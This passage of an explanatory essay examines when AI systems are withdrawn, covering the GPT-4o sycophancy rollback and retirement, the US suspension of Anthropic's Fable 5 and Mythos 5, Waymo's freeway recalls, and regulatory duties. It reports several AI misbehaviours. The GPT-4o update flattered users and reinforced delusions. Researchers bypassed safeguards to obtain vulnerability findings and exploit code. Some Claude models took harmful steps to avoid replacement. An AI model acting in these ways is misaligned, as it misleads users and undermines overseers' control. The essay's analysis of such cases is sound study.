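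The live comparison was a poor check for this fault. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. A test of whether users liked the result was therefore likely to reward the same fault. OpenAI initially thought that several changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial separately.

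The testers' unease deserved more weight, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of harmful updates and 20 per cent of harmless ones. Their unease then triples the odds of harm from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25 per cent. If users like a flattering update as much as a good one, a favourable user comparison does not change that probability, however many users take part. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts prove right, but it has since promised to block releases on the basis of such judgements even when the user comparison looks good.

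To monitor for the fault after release, OpenAI needed a definition of it more than it needed data. A cumulative-sum chart of the kind described earlier can detect a jump from 0.4 to 5 per cent with only about 220 scored answers. ChatGPT produces that many almost instantly, but OpenAI would have had to score them for sycophancy.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, so age was not a factor in that decision. OpenAI retired the model separately and in stages. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It removed a version tuned for chat from the API in the same month. Two pinned versions from 2024 remain available through the API until 14 January 2027, when the older one will be 29 months old.

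Some people argued for ending GPT-4o on safety grounds. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* quotes a critic who considered the model especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and who saw the users' campaign to keep it as further evidence of the danger. The campaign is weak evidence by itself, because people also become attached to products that help them. OpenAI gave low use as its reason, and the timetable fits that better than an urgent safety concern, since pinned versions stay on the API for eleven months after the model's removal from ChatGPT.

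### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

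The letter ordering the suspension cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

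According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. It also quotes an unnamed official who called the order "a last resort" after hours of failed talks.

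Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the model with. Withdrawing Fable 5 prevents only the harm attackers could do with it beyond what they could do with the best alternative. Anthropic's tests suggest that this additional harm was close to zero for the reported technique. The government may have been more concerned about the capabilities a further bypass could unlock, because the underlying model was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other. A temporary stop is easier to defend if the harm from such a bypass could be large and irreversible. Outsiders cannot judge how likely that harm was without the evidence the government relied on.

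The order was also a blunt way to reduce the risk, because it sorted users by nationality rather than by what they were doing with the models. Rozenshtein points out that restricting foreign employees' access could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used export regulations, which allow it to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether those regulations cover access to a running model.

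The models returned in two steps. On 26 June, the department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the Commerce Secretary's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

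By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99 per cent figure covers only the reported technique. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors for repeated attempts. Neither Anthropic nor the government published a success rate at which the models would have to be withdrawn again.

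### Waymo's freeway pauses

Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with closed freeway lanes months before California intervened. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events the next day. The Washington Times (2026) reports that seven more cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

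Waymo restricted its freeway driving in May, and on 8 June, 58 days after the first event, it decided to issue a recall. A software recall usually means an update, so the cars need not return to a factory. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* says affected cars would take other routes until they were updated. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the recall, gives 16 June as the start date for the update and 3,871 as the number of vehicles.

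After the problem came back, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

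Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the country but continued to carry passengers on city streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company's cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas. Within days, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) says in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and that Waymo still had no final fix in late November.

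Nobody reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane fault. The decision therefore rested on what Nowlan and Heap would have called potential failures, which are signs of a danger that appear before it does harm. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes did not counter this evidence, because closed lanes make up only a small part of its driving.

Restricting a system removes the dangerous use without repairing the fault. In the earlier sum of p_k × q_k for the overall failure rate, the pause sets the share p_k of freeway driving to zero and leaves its failure probability q_k unchanged. The reduction in risk may be smaller than it appears, since many of those passengers still travel, by slower routes that have their own risks.

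To lift the restriction, Waymo needs evidence about the new software. It needs to count both the closures the cars enter and the closures they encounter, so that it can calculate the rate of entry. Under the zero-failure bound, showing that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000 takes 30,000 closures without an entry. Simulations could provide many of these if they resemble real roadworks closely enough. The June update did not end the problem, which is a reason to ask for more than a few weeks without an entry.

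Two earlier recalls show other ways Waymo has acted on a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. Waymo found through its own monitoring that, on 22 September, a car had driven on before a school bus retracted its stop arm. A software release introduced this fault, so the cars' years on the road did not matter. In a recall over flooded roads, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing a full remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

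### How the cases compare

| Case | Signal | Who noticed | Time from onset to action | What stopped | Was age a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retirements | New releases, limited capacity, falling use | The developer | No fault to date from; notice ranges from two weeks to over six months | One version at a time | Only because newer versions existed |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Sycophantic replies | Some testers before release, then users | 3 days to new instructions, about 5 to full rollback | The update; an older version returned | No |
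| GPT-4o retirement, 2026 | Very low use | OpenAI | No fault named | ChatGPT access first, the API in stages | Only because newer versions existed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon researchers | 3 days after release | Both models, for everyone | No |
| Waymo, spring 2026 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Waymo's reviewers; a passenger described one | First event 11 April, freeways restricted in May | Freeway driving | No |
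| Waymo, November 2026 | More entries, and a car that tried to pass a police car | California's regulator cited them | 7 months after the first known entry | Freeway driving; city service continued | No |

The systems withdrawn for faults were often new, but this does not show that new systems are more dangerous. Companies and outside researchers watch new releases closely, and a popular one may get more use in a week than an old one gets in a year. A slow decline in an old system would produce fewer complaints and might never lead to a public withdrawal. The cases also include only withdrawals that became public. Developers may have quietly reversed many other updates after a test caught a fault, and those would be better examples of monitoring that works.

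### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. An organisation that uses the system must suspend that use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

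These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, including the medical devices discussed earlier. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and it may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

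The numbers in these duties are mostly deadlines. A provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system, 10 if somebody has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These periods start only when somebody learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. American recall law similarly gives a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect after deciding that it has one, and Waymo took 58 days to reach that decision.

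In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 covers the end of a system's life. NIST asks organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, without creating new risks, and to decide who is responsible for switching off or replacing a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Each organisation decides for itself how much risk to tolerate.

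Federal agencies face a firmer rule under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. An agency may therefore have to stop using a system because nobody has done the required checks, even if it has never failed. This resembles the stricter burden of proof described earlier.

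A federal procurement clause of September 2026 covers notice of model changes. An agency can use such notice to know when to test again, but someone still has to decide which results would end the contract.

The AI Act, NIST's framework and the budget office's memorandum don't set a maximum age or a general failure rate at which a system must be taken out of use. A single limit would hardly suit both a hiring tool and a sepsis alarm. But without one, the provider or agency that wants to keep a system usually decides how much deterioration is too much. It can make that decision more credible by writing down a threshold before it sees the results.

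### What retirement leaves behind

Developers usually keep a model's weights after retiring it from service. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. Stored weights make a mistaken retirement reversible and would let researchers test an old version with new methods. They can also be stolen, so someone has to guard them for as long as they exist.

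Anthropic says that retiring a model brings its own safety risks. In tests described in its deprecation commitments, some Claude models took harmful steps to avoid being replaced. Researchers also lose access to a model they may want to compare with later ones. Anthropic now interviews models before it retires them. After a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, it published advice for users who have to move from a model they value.

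A model may still be running somewhere after its official retirement date. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Anthropic's service set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anyone who withdraws a model because of a fault would have to end these forms of access too.

Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so the decision to release them matters more than any later decision to withdraw them. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a warning, but each owner decides whether to act on it. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that OpenAI could not have reversed the update if the model had been open source. If 95 per cent of 1,000 downloaders deleted a faulty version, 50 copies would remain, and any of their owners could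 share it again.

Users of a retired version also need a replacement. At Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail, so the kitchen shop's assistant would stop working and the owner would notice at once. Google often redirects requests to another model instead. On 1 December 2026, a month after announcing the change, it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Less than three months earlier, it had said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay in service "until further notice". Redirection avoids an interruption, which could matter a great deal to a hospital or an emergency line. But if the shop's owner missed the announcement, the assistant would now be answering questions about gas hobs with a model the shop has never tested.
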